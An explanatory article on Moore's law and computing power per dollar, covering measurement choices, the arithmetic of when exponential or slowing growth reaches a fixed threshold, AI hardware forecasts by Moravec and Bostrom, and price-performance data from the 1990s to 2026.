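# Exponential growth in computing power per dollar and the claim that any fixed threshold will be reached

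## Moore's law, computing power per dollar and how they are measured

Computing power per dollar, also called price-performance, is the number of operations per second that one dollar of computer hardware provides, usually adjusted for inflation. It has risen by many factors of ten since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. Over long stretches the rise has been roughly exponential, growing by about the same percentage every year. A quantity that keeps growing this way eventually exceeds any fixed number. Since at least the late 1980s, forecasters have used this fact to predict when human-level artificial intelligence will arrive. They estimate how much computing power such a machine would need, then extend the trend to find the year in which a given budget will buy it. Most people know the trend as Moore's law, although Gordon Moore's original law was about the number of components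 on a chip.

### What Moore observed

In 1965 Moore directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits, chips that carry many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components to a simple chip lowers the cost per component, because the same silicon and package hold more of them. Beyond some number, too many chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore estimated that this number had roughly doubled every year. He saw no technical obstacle ahead and expected the rate to hold for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

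In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that his 1965 graph began with a single transistor from 1959, which counted as one component, or 2⁰. Sixteen annual doublings give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 components in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the line ran through only five points, and Moore did not expect it to be very precise.

Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, revised the rate ten years later in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). He split the growth in components per chip since 1959, about 65,000-fold on the annual-doubling line, into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together made 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. The newest memory chips already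 packed their components almost edge to edge, so he expected at most another factor of four from such designs. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Growth in fact slowed at once, because the new Intel memory chips he had counted on to keep up the old pace for a while never reached the market.

Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) is much more critical of these forecasts. Tuomi points out that the memory chip Moore used to confirm his first forecast held 16,384 bits, well short of 65,000 components even on a generous count, and that Intel soon withdrew it. He also notes that Moore switched from counting the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component in 1965 to counting those on the most complex chip available in 1975. Moore had argued in his 1995 talk that the two counts could never be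 far apart, because costs rise so steeply beyond the cheapest point.

### From components to computing power per dollar

Both of Moore's statements are about how many components fit on a chip, not a computer's speed or price. According to Tuomi, people began to describe Moore's law in the 1980s as a doubling of transistors every 18 months, at the start of the 1990s as a doubling of microprocessor power, and later that decade as a doubling of the computing power available at a fixed cost. Each step adds an assumption: that more transistors mean more processing, that the whole computer speeds up along with its processor, and that the market passes the gain on to buyers. Moore disowned the 18-month figure ("I said one year, and then two years"), and by 1995 he said the name had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that forms a straight line on semi-log paper. The futurist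 Ray Kurzweil's chart *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* plots calculations per second per $1,000, and its sources include a chronology of machines built before chips existed.

Transistor counts can mislead about computing power. Many transistors store data and do no arithmetic. Tuomi's example is Intel's Celeron processor, which had 7.5 million transistors when it came out in 1998. A version released a few months later at the same clock speed had 19 million, and the extra transistors were memory. Processors also differ in how much they do per tick of their internal clock. The chip in the original IBM PC needed about twelve ticks for an average instruction, while the processors of 2002 could finish three or more instructions per tick. A fast processor also spends much of its time waiting for data, because its links to external memory are far slower than the connections inside it.

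Computing power per dollar can also diverge from transistor counts because prices change. The H100, which NVIDIA released in 2022 and which became a standard chip for training AI systems, has 80 billion transistors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for one in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. With the same number of transistors and the same speed, the chip provided about 15% more computing power per dollar in 2025.

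The popular version does have some basis. Smaller transistors are faster as well as cheaper, so the quantities have tended to rise together. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation Over Time*, found that the performance of personal computers doubled about every 1.5 years between 1981 and 2009. They say that the 18-month rule for performance is correct for the microprocessor era, and that Moore never stated it. But they measured performance per machine, which shows little about how much computing power a dollar bought.

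### Units, graphs and growth rates

Data on computing power from the 1990s and earlier are usually given in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) gives a simplified formula, in which MIPS equals the clock rate divided by the number of clock cycles per instruction, then by a million. By convention, a VAX 11-780, a popular computer of the late 1970s, is rated at one MIPS. The unit's weakness is that instructions differ in size, so a machine that handles 32 bits at a time does more with each instruction than one that handles eight.

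The usual unit for AI hardware is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of work, such as the total arithmetic used to train an AI system. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations a machine performs per second, and a teraFLOP/s is a trillion (10¹²) of them per second. A chip running continuously at 1,000 teraFLOP/s for a year would perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP.

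On an ordinary graph, growth of this size looks flat until the last few years, so forecasters use a semi-log plot. Its horizontal axis shows time on an ordinary scale, and its vertical axis is logarithmic, so each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth. Moore drew his 1965 graph this way, with each step representing a doubling.

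The slope of such a line has several equivalent descriptions. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year (g = 0.49 for 49%), then

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

time per factor of ten = ln 10 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The second is always about 3.32 times the first.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Time per factor of ten | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 2.2 years | 7.3 years | 23-fold |
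| 41.4% (Moore's rate of 1975) | 2 years | 6.6 years | 32-fold |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 54-fold |
| 58.7% (the popular 18 months) | 1.5 years | 5.0 years | 100-fold |
| 100% (Moore's rate of 1965) | 1 year | 3.3 years | 1,024-fold |

Some authors give the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year, which is one divided by the number of years a tenfold increase takes. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* reports the growth rate for one dataset as a doubling time of 2.46 years, a tenfold increase every 8.17 years, and 0.122 orders of magnitude per year.

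Percentage growth rates are easy to misread. Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, on which a doubling every year counts as 69% rather than 100%. A fall in price and the matching rise in performance per dollar also have different percentages. If the price of a computation falls by 50% a year, computing power per dollar grows by 100%. Tuomi seems to have confused the two. He reports that quality-adjusted computer prices had been falling by 20 to 30% a year up to the early 1990s, and converts this to a halving every 45 or 32 months. Those are the doubling times for growth of 20 and 30%. A price that falls by 20% a year halves in about 37 months, and one that falls by 30% halves in about 23. His conclusion still holds, because halving every 18 months requires a fall of 37% a year, but the margin is smaller than he thought.

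### The choices behind any figure

Anyone who compiles a figure for FLOP/s per dollar has to decide what counts as an operation and what counts as the price, and these choices can change the figure more than years of technical progress do.

Measured computing power depends most on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which covers the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI training, uses 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal digits. AI programs can often use less precise numbers, which modern chips process much faster in special circuits called tensor cores. NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100 at 67 teraFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 1,979 for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 for 8-bit numbers. The last two figures assume "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips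 zeros that fall in a set pattern. They halve without it, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*.

At the 2023 price of $30,000, the H100 provides 2.2 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic, 33 billion in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, and 132 billion in 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. The highest figure is 59 times the lowest. Computing power per dollar would take about ten years to grow that much at 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for recent purchases of AI chips.

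Adjusting for inflation changes the same chip's result far less. By Epoch AI's figures, $30,000 in early 2023 is equivalent to about $32,500 in late 2025, which lowers the 32-bit result from 2.2 to 2.1 billion. Over longer periods, the adjustment and the choice of price index matter more. Our World in Data uses consumer prices because it has no index specific to AI, and reasons that they at least capture what else the money could have bought. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI uses a producer price index for the data industry. Nordhaus estimates that between 1850 and 2006 computation became about 7 trillion times cheaper relative to the general price level and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to the cost of an hour's labour.

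One way to avoid the precision problem, used in Epoch AI's study of purchases, is to multiply a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each. The H100 then scores the same in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so switching to lower precision does not count as progress. Whether it should count depends on the program, since a user whose system trains just as well on 8-bit numbers does benefit from the switch.

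All of these are peak speeds from a specification sheet. Real programs seldom reach them, because the software, the memory and the network between chips slow the arithmetic down. A program that kept a chip at 40% of its peak would get 40% of the advertised computing power per dollar. Nordhaus avoids this problem by timing machines on standard tasks, but the tasks had to change as computers did, from adding columns of figures to playing chess and compiling programs, so he had to splice the results into one series. Manufacturers also learned to tune their software to the tests, as Tuomi recounts.

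The price of computing can be either the purchase price of a machine or the hourly rent for one. The purchase price gives FLOP/s per dollar and usually leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. The rent covers those costs and the owner's profit, and gives FLOP per dollar. Converting between the two measures requires assuming how long the machine lasts and how heavily it is used. Nordhaus assumes 2,000 hours of use a year, roughly an office working year. A machine running continuously would do more than four times as much work for the same capital cost.

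Estimates also differ in how much of the server around a chip they include in its price. Epoch AI's purchase study counts only the card or module that carries the chip, while its analysis with the producer price index uses an eighth of the price of a whole eight-GPU server. The price also depends on who is buying. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, while a dollar spent on the best chip in the study, Google's TPU v6e, bought 3.6 × 10¹². Part of that gap arises because Google built the chip for its own data centres, so Epoch AI records what Google paid its manufacturing partners, whereas it records NVIDIA's chips at a selling price that includes NVIDIA's large margin.

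These measurement choices affect forecasts because they can change the slope of the line on the semi-log plot. A choice that multiplied every figure by a constant would only move the line up or down. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes gains beyond the basic trend to new number formats and tensor cores, so a series that switches to them partway grows faster than one that stays with 32 bits. The selection of products also matters. In the GPU dataset with the overall doubling time of 2.46 years, the GPUs used for machine learning had a doubling time of 2.07 years.

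Despite these difficulties, AI forecasters adopted the trend because hardware prices and speeds had been recorded for decades, while progress towards machine intelligence had no comparable scale. They also used it because training an AI system of a given size gets cheaper as computing power per dollar rises. The roboticist Hans Moravec devised one of the performance measures that Nordhaus uses, and the forecasting group AI Impacts later gathered the various price series in *Trends in the cost of computing*.

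## Why steady exponential growth passes any fixed target

Moravec's best-known forecast shows how the argument usually runs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that a computer would need about 100 million MIPS to match a human brain. He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, and suggested a price of about $1,000. He then extended the historical growth in MIPS per $1,000 and concluded that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s. Forecasts of this kind rest on four premises:

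1. Computing power per dollar has grown exponentially.
2. The growth will last until computing power per dollar reaches the target.
3. The target is a fixed number, in the same unit as the trend.
4. Reaching the target matters for the event in the forecast, such as the arrival of machines with human-level intelligence.

The first three imply that the trend will reach the target, and when. The broader claim, that growth will pass any fixed target, requires growth that never stops.

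A target must be in the same unit as the trend, which is easy to overlook. For Our World in Data's series, that unit is peak 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price. Some targets are instead total amounts of arithmetic, in FLOP, which a forecaster must divide by a budget and a running time to get FLOP/s per dollar. For example, performing 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days on chips worth $10 million takes about 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar, if the chips run at peak speed throughout. The H100 at its 2023 price is about two doublings short of this in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, and nearly six doublings short in 32-bit arithmetic.

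### The crossing date

Let c be computing power per dollar today, d its doubling time and H the threshold. After t years computing power per dollar is

P(t) = c × 2^(t/d)

and it reaches H at

t = d × log₂(H/c)

where log₂(H/c) is the number of doublings between the start and the target. This is a finite number for every finite H. The same result follows without logarithms. Each doubling adds at least c, because the quantity never falls below its starting value, so after n doublings it is at least (n + 1) × c. That exceeds H once n is larger than H/c. The real number of doublings is usually far smaller, because each one adds twice as much as the one before.

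For the same reason, most of the growth toward a fixed target comes near the end. Jim Gray pointed out in his Turing Award talk, *What Next?* (Gray, 1999), that if computing doubles every 18 months, the industry will build as much processing power in the next 18 months as in all of history. The trend is only halfway to the target one doubling before reaching it, and about a thousandth of the way there ten doublings before.

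In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec whether the largest computers or the typical ones set the pace of AI research. Moravec replied with a simple case in which a researcher's computer starts at 100 MIPS, AI needs 10⁸ MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or 19.9 doublings, so he expected full AI in about year 20. The table gives the wait for this gap and two others at three doubling times, the last of which is the 2.46 years that Epoch AI found for one dataset of GPUs.

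| Gap between start and target | Doubling every year | Doubling every 1.5 years | Doubling every 2.46 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 10 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| Millionfold | 20 years | 30 years | 49 years |
| Billionfold | 30 years | 45 years | 74 years |

Reading down a column shows that the size of the target matters little, since a threshold that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the crossing date by only ten doubling times. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on this in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he applied the same arithmetic to the fastest supercomputers. He took two estimates of the brain's processing power, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and started from a machine that performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second in December 1997. He dated the lower target to 2004 with a doubling time of 12 months and to 2008 with one of 18 months.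 For the higher target he got about 2015 and 2024. (The formula gives 2014 and 2022.) A thousandfold uncertainty about the brain therefore moved his dates by 11 to 16 years. He remarked that another factor of ten would add only three to five years.

An error in the doubling time is more serious, because it changes the whole wait in proportion and so matters more for distant targets. A tenfold error in the threshold changes the wait by 3.3 doublings at any distance. Moravec's 1998 article gives a doubling time of two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, a millionfold increase would take 40, 30 and 20 years respectively. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 49% growth a year since 2023 has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, so the same increase would take between 27 and 45 years.

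### How much slowing the argument can survive

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but a weaker condition is enough. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the logarithmic growth rates in successive years, where growth of 37% counts as ln 1.37 = 0.315. After n years

P(n) = c × e^(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

so the trend reaches H when the rates add up to ln(H/c). It passes every fixed target if and only if the running total grows without limit. When growth is never negative, this means that the yearly rates, added up for ever, must have no finite sum. Ordinary percentage rates can replace logarithmic ones in this test, since for positive growth one sum is finite exactly when the other is.

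Continued improvement doesn't guarantee that a fixed target will be reached, because the rate of improvement can keep falling without ever reaching zero and still add up to very little. People often overlook this. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, argued in 2016 that video games will become indistinguishable from reality given "any rate of improvement at all", even a rate a thousand times slower than today's, as Gizmodo reported. He is right if the rate drops to a thousandth of its old value and stays there. Something that doubled every 1,700 years instead of every 1.7 would still grow a millionfold in about 34,000 years. The writer Sam Harris makes a similar assumption about machine intelligence. According to Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence*, he argues that AI must eventually overtake humans if it keeps getting better, even if Moore's law doesn't continue. The same post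 also objects that Harris measures intelligence on a single scale.

Suppose computing power per dollar grows at 37% a year at first, and its logarithmic rate then halves every decade. Growth is down to 17% a year after ten years, 8% after twenty and 1% after fifty, but it never stops. Adding up the rates for ever gives

0.315 × 10 / ln 2 ≈ 4.54

and e^4.54 is about 94. Computing power per dollar never exceeds 94 times its starting value, and a target of 100 times the start stays out of reach for ever. Steady growth at 37% would pass that target in under 15 years.

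Now suppose the rate instead falls in inverse proportion to time. If it starts at 37% and has halved by year ten, as before, it is a third of its original value in year 20 and a quarter in year 30. The sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so this trend does pass every target, though it can take an extremely long time. The table compares the three cases, with computing power per dollar starting at 1.

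| Years | Steady 37% a year | Rate halves every decade | Rate falls as 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 540 | 30 | 32 |
| 30 | 12,600 | 53 | 79 |
| 50 | 6.9 million | 81 | 280 |
| 100 | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 93 | 1,900 |

After twenty years the two slowing trends stand at 30 and 32, a difference smaller than the errors in most price data. One of them will never reach 100, while the other will reach a million after about 800 years. So even when past data show that growth is slowing, we can't use them to tell which of these two paths it will follow.

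Both kinds of slowing appear in the literature. Bostrom notes that physics limits how densely matter can process information. Once growth reaches that limit, it would have to come from spreading through space, and since nothing travels faster than light, the volume within reach grows at most as t³. The logarithmic rate is then 3/t, so total computing power could still pass any target, but much later than on an exponential trend. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, proposes a revised law in which growth stays high but gradually slows, and cautiously bets that it will last another twenty years. Whether such growth reaches a distant target depends on how quickly it slows. Actual growth also varies from year to year, which makes the crossing date less certain but doesn't change the condition on the running total.

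### Targets that move

If the target also grows, doubling every m years while computing power per dollar doubles every d years, the gap closes at a rate of 1/d − 1/m doublings a year. With a doubling time of 18 months for computing power per dollar and three years for the target, a millionfold gap takes 60 years to close, twice as long as with a fixed target. If the target doubles as fast as computing power per dollar or faster, the gap never closes.

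When people use better computers to attempt bigger problems, the size of the problems they can handle may grow more slowly than computing power. Frenkel (2012) notes in *Simulations* that doubling the length, width and height of a simulated block of material requires at least eight times as much computation. Each doubling in length therefore takes at least three doublings of computing power. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the length of the largest feasible block still grows exponentially, but it doubles every four and a half years at best.

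Exhaustive search benefits much less from growth in computing power. A program that tries every combination of n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ combinations to check, so each additional choice, or bit, doubles the work. Each doubling of computing power therefore adds only one bit to the largest problem the program can solve, and exponential growth in computing power produces linear growth in problem size. With an 18-month doubling time, someone who can search at most 60 bits today could search 80 bits in 30 years. They could search a fixed 128-bit problem after 68 doublings, or 102 years. But someone choosing a secret key can immediately make it 20 bits longer, which offsets 30 years of progress.

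In AI forecasts, the threshold has mostly moved because forecasters changed their minds. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes raising his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. He also came to envisage a cheaper machine. At first he imagined an Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars. In the 1980s he expected 10¹³ operations per second from a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he expected 10¹⁴ from a $1,000 computer by about 2030. Per dollar, the 1990s target was a hundred times higher than the 1980s one. His date hardly changed, because he had meanwhile concluded that computing costs were falling faster.

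### Larger budgets

A buyer can also reach a threshold sooner by spending more. Total computing power is computing power per dollar multiplied by the budget, so multiplying the budget once by k brings the crossing date forward by d × log₂ k, where d is the doubling time. Because of the logarithm, a large increase in spending moves the date only a little, as does a large error in the threshold. Bostrom gives the example of a computer that the US government had ordered for $94 million, with twice the speed of the fastest machine of 1997. Doubling the size of a machine gains only one doubling time, which was 12 to 18 months by his figures.

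Moravec's exchange with Hanson contains a more extreme version. In his model, 1,000 researchers have one standard computer each. If half of them lose their jobs and the rest get twice the computing power, the hardware for AI arrives in year 19 instead of year 20. If 125 researchers each get eight times the computing power, it arrives in year 17, and if ten each get a hundred times, it arrives in year 14. Moravec doubted that so few people could make the necessary discoveries in time.

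Some early forecasts relied more on spending than on the price trend. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in the 1970s, Moravec estimated the gap between existing computers and human-equivalent ones at a factor of a million and argued that it could be closed in ten years, which would require a doubling every six months. By his later account, the cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold per decade at the time, so the remaining factor of 10,000 would have to come from spending more or using the available technology better.

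A budget that grows every year has a much larger effect than a single increase, because its growth multiplies that of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year and the cost of training frontier AI systems by a factor of 3.5. Their product is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth it reports for the computing used in training, though the figures cover different periods. At fivefold yearly growth, a millionfold increase takes less than nine years, compared with about 35 from better performance per dollar alone.

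Spending can't keep growing this fast for long. At 3.5 times a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, in about nine years. A budget with an upper limit can raise total computing power only by a limited factor, so budget growth alone can't take it past every target. Once the budget stops growing, the date of reaching a target again depends on computing power per dollar.

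### When it pays to wait

If computers improve quickly enough, someone with a very long calculation may finish sooner by waiting for a faster machine. Five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when this is so, in a light-hearted paper that they said had taken two days to write. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, consider a job that would take N months on the best machine the budget can buy today. If the owner waits s months before buying a computer, the job finishes after

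T(s) = s + N × 2^(−s/d)

months, where d is now also in months. The first term is the wait and the second is the running time on the newer machine. At first, each month of waiting costs one month and shortens the run by N × ln 2 / d months. Waiting therefore pays only if N is greater than d / ln 2, which is 26 months at the doubling time of 18 months that they used. At 49% growth a year it would be about 30 months.

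For longer jobs, setting the derivative of T(s) to zero gives the best wait:

s = (d / ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2 / d)

At that point the job takes d / ln 2 months to run, whatever its original length. A 41.2-month job is best delayed by a year, and then finishes about three months earlier than if it had started at once. A job that would take a century is best delayed by a little over eight years, and then finishes after ten and a half years in total. Even a million-year job could finish in about 30 years. As with the crossing date, the time to completion grows only with the logarithm of the size of the task.

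Frenkel, a chemist at Cambridge, applies the same calculation to a race between two research groups, one starting immediately and one waiting. With his figures, the group that waits can win only if the job takes more than 2.17 years, which is again 26 months. He adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point, so the waiting rule depends on the law holding through the wait. The rule also assumes that the owner can't upgrade the machine during the run and gains nothing from partial results. Astronomers did take the rule seriously in planning. *Computational Asteroseismology* cites it when discussing what should replace a specialised parallel computer. Processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since that computer was completed.

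*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2022) applies the idea to a developer who must finish training an AI system by a deadline and wants to know when to start to get the most computing done by then. The best length for the run is 1/g, where g is the logarithmic growth rate of computing power per dollar. Since g equals ln 2 / d, this is the same as the astronomers' result. With a doubling time of 2.46 years, the best length is 3.6 years. Better algorithms and bigger budgets are further reasons to wait, so their growth rates add to g. Including algorithms cuts the best length to 1.2 years, and including both cuts it to six and a half months. If the developer can add new chips during the run, however, a growing budget is no longer a reason to delay, because the new money can buy chips for a run already under way.

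Epoch AI later estimated that the longest worthwhile training run is 8.6 months, assuming faster algorithmic progress and leaving out the effect of budgets. The training times of the largest language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. These results apply to developers who buy their chips. Developers who rent have reason to wait even longer and then train briefly on many more chips.

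Hanson applied an extreme version of this reasoning to AI research as a whole. He wrote to Moravec that if a larger workforce were no less efficient, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. But research, unlike a calculation, has no known length. Moravec expected AI to require a great deal of trial and error, with many contributions depending on luck, and a field that stopped work until the hardware was ready would run no trials in those years.

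## What the price data show from the 1990s to 2026

The wait for a threshold is proportional to the doubling time of computing power per dollar, and the growth rate has changed several times. Researchers who studied the 1990s found that computing power per dollar nearly doubled every year. Between about 2005 and 2021, most series grew by 15 to 40% a year, depending on which chips the researchers chose and how they counted. For AI chips, computing power per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with nearly all of that growth in the second half of the period.

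### The fast growth of the late twentieth century

Much of the early record comes from data in Moravec's *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), which plots MIPS per $1,000 for 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997, starting with mechanical calculators. This measure rose about a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two. Moravec put the rate in the late 1990s at a thousandfold per decade, or a doubling every year. His points curve upward on a semi-log plot, so the growth rate itself was rising. The points for the 1990s also lie closer together than earlier ones, which he thought was because stronger competition was driving poor-value computers off the market sooner.

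Gray split the same history into three straight lines. On his graph, performance per dollar doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960 (10% a year), every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985 (35% a year), and every year after that (100% a year). Later in the talk, he credited the yearly doubling since 1985 to hardware improving by 60% a year and software by 40% a year. These combine to give 124% a year, somewhat more than a doubling, while hardware alone would double performance per dollar about every 18 months. His examples at that point were databases and sorting programs, where better software raises the measured speed. A forecaster who attributed the yearly doubling to hardware alone, and then added an allowance for better software, would count some of the software gains twice.

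Nordhaus used 253 devices and a more careful statistical method. He found a break in the trend at about 1944, although the data can't distinguish that year from those around it. Before the break, the productivity of calculating machines rose by around 3% a year, about as fast as that of the economy as a whole. Afterwards it grew rapidly in every decade, with a slower spell in the 1970s and a significant acceleration from 1985. Between the median machines of the 1980s and the 1990s, the cost of a unit of computing power fell about 2,300-fold after inflation, and between those of the 1990s and 2000–2006 it fell another 150-fold. His logarithmic rates convert to annual growth in computing power per dollar of 110% over the first interval and 83% over the second.

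His medians also show that the price of computing can change a lot while the machines themselves change little. The median computer of the 1980s was only twice as powerful as that of the 1970s and had half as much fast memory, but its computing power cost about a twelfth as much per unit, probably because small, cheap personal computers had joined the sample.

An earlier version of Nordhaus's study, from 2001, gives lower figures. According to AI Impacts, it found average growth of 55% a year since 1940, less than 30% in the 1960s and 1970s, and around 80% since 1980. AI Impacts also reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* found that MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years over the long run, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years. FLOP/s per dollar had grown tenfold every 7.7 years, with an interval of 6.5 to 9.2. Like Nordhaus, they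 saw growth in MIPS per dollar slow for a time and then speed up, to a tenfold gain every 3.5 years.

The difference between Sandberg and Bostrom's two long-run figures matters because a trend in MIPS doesn't show when a target in FLOP/s will be reached. They estimated that a computer's FLOP/s rises as its MIPS to the power 0.89, so a machine with ten times the MIPS has only about 7.8 times the FLOP/s. That would lengthen the 5.6 years for MIPS to about 6.3 years for FLOP/s, which explains some, but not most, of the gap.

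These estimates agree well about the 1980s and 1990s, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they share data. Nordhaus and Gray both drew on Moravec. Sandberg and Bostrom relied on processor prices compiled by John McCallum, which Nordhaus also used for machines up to 2003. Another series, by Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber, extends data that also came largely from Moravec. It shows MIPS per dollar growing by 77% a year from 2000 to 2014, but AI Impacts notes an apparent sharp decline in the last few years of the series.

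AI Impacts put much less trust in another source, a Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware able to perform a billion FLOP/s, which implied a tenfold improvement roughly every three years after 1997. The list's price for 2015 was less than a tenth of the lowest price AI Impacts could find, and AI Impacts found nothing to support it in half an hour of checking.

### The slowdown after 2005

Growth in computing power per dollar slowed for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 for CPUs. It matched each chip's price to its speed on SPEC, an industry suite of real programs, but left out the rest of the computer, which Nordhaus had included.

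Their tables list the annual fall in the cost of computing as 19.5, 9.0 and 1.4% for three successive periods, but these figures are changes in the base-10 logarithm, multiplied by 100. Converted to ordinary percentages, computing power per dollar grew by about 57% a year from 2000 to 2005, 23% from 2005 to 2015, and 3% from 2015 to 2022. Together, these rates give a gain of a little over 90-fold, which fits their remark that the cost fell by about two orders of magnitude over the whole period. Had the 2000–2005 rate continued to 2022, the gain would have been about 19,000-fold.

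Each of these rates is an average over four tests with very different results. Two tests measure how many tasks a chip completes in a given time, so chips with many cores (separate processors on one piece of silicon) do better on them. The other two measure how quickly the chip finishes a single task. From 2000 to 2005, computing power per dollar grew by 80 to 82% a year on the multi-task tests, almost exactly the rate in Nordhaus's medians for the start of the century, but by only 29 and 43% on the single-task tests. After 2015, it still grew by 10 to 13% a year on the multi-task tests, but on the single-task test with floating-point arithmetic, the cost of computing rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up the price of chips that do well on this test, and that shortages during the pandemic may have made things worse,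 although the slowdown began before the pandemic.

The dates of the slowdown are less certain than its size. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 as break points in advance. They picked 2005 because by then chipmakers could no longer use an older method of raising speed without using more power, and 2015 to make the periods roughly equal in length. The regression therefore shows that growth was slower after each date than before it, but not that the change happened in that year.

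Buyers whose programs could run on GPUs could partly offset the slowdown by switching to them. AI Impacts reviewed recent prices in 2017 and found GPUs much cheaper per FLOP/s than CPUs, rented computers or supercomputers. The largest supercomputers cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, and the cheapest popular CPU in one set of benchmarks cost about $0.71. A price series for a single kind of chip would not show the large gain in computing power per dollar from switching.

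The average buyer's gain from the switch to GPUs depends on how many people switched, and nobody has good figures for that. Coyle and Hampton therefore combined CPUs and GPUs under three assumptions about the GPU share. Growth from 2015 to 2022 was 4% a year if GPUs made up 5% of computing by the end of the period. It was 15% with weights taken from the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, where the GPU share reached 45%, and 21% with a share that rose quickly to 50%. Their abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier". In their tables, however, growth in all three combined series had already fallen from about 55% a year before 2005 to between 23% and 26% in the following decade. The mid-2010s slowdown is the doubtful one, because it almost disappears when GPUs have a large enough weight.

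### Two estimates for the same GPUs

GPUs also improved more slowly than computers had in the 1990s, but researchers disagree about how much. AI Impacts found in 2017 that the cheapest computing power, in 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or by 15 to 26% a year. It estimated this range by eye from a graph of list prices and peak speeds for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, which it read as showing an improvement of either half an order of magnitude in eight years or a full order of magnitude in ten.

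As a check, AI Impacts used old copies of a web page on which the benchmarking firm Passmark ranked GPUs by value for money. These showed performance per dollar growing at a rate of tenfold in 12 years, with no sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017. However, AI Impacts warned that it had found errors mainly by noticing unbelievable results, so any remaining errors would tend to favour results it found believable.

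Epoch AI later fitted a trend to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. This rate is well above the range AI Impacts found, even though Epoch AI's data cover all the years AI Impacts studied.

The longer period doesn't explain the difference. Coyle and Hampton divided Epoch AI's data at 2015 and found growth of 39% a year before that date and 21% after it, again after conversion. For 2011 to 2017, four years at the first rate and two at the second average 32% a year, almost the same as Epoch AI's result for the whole period.

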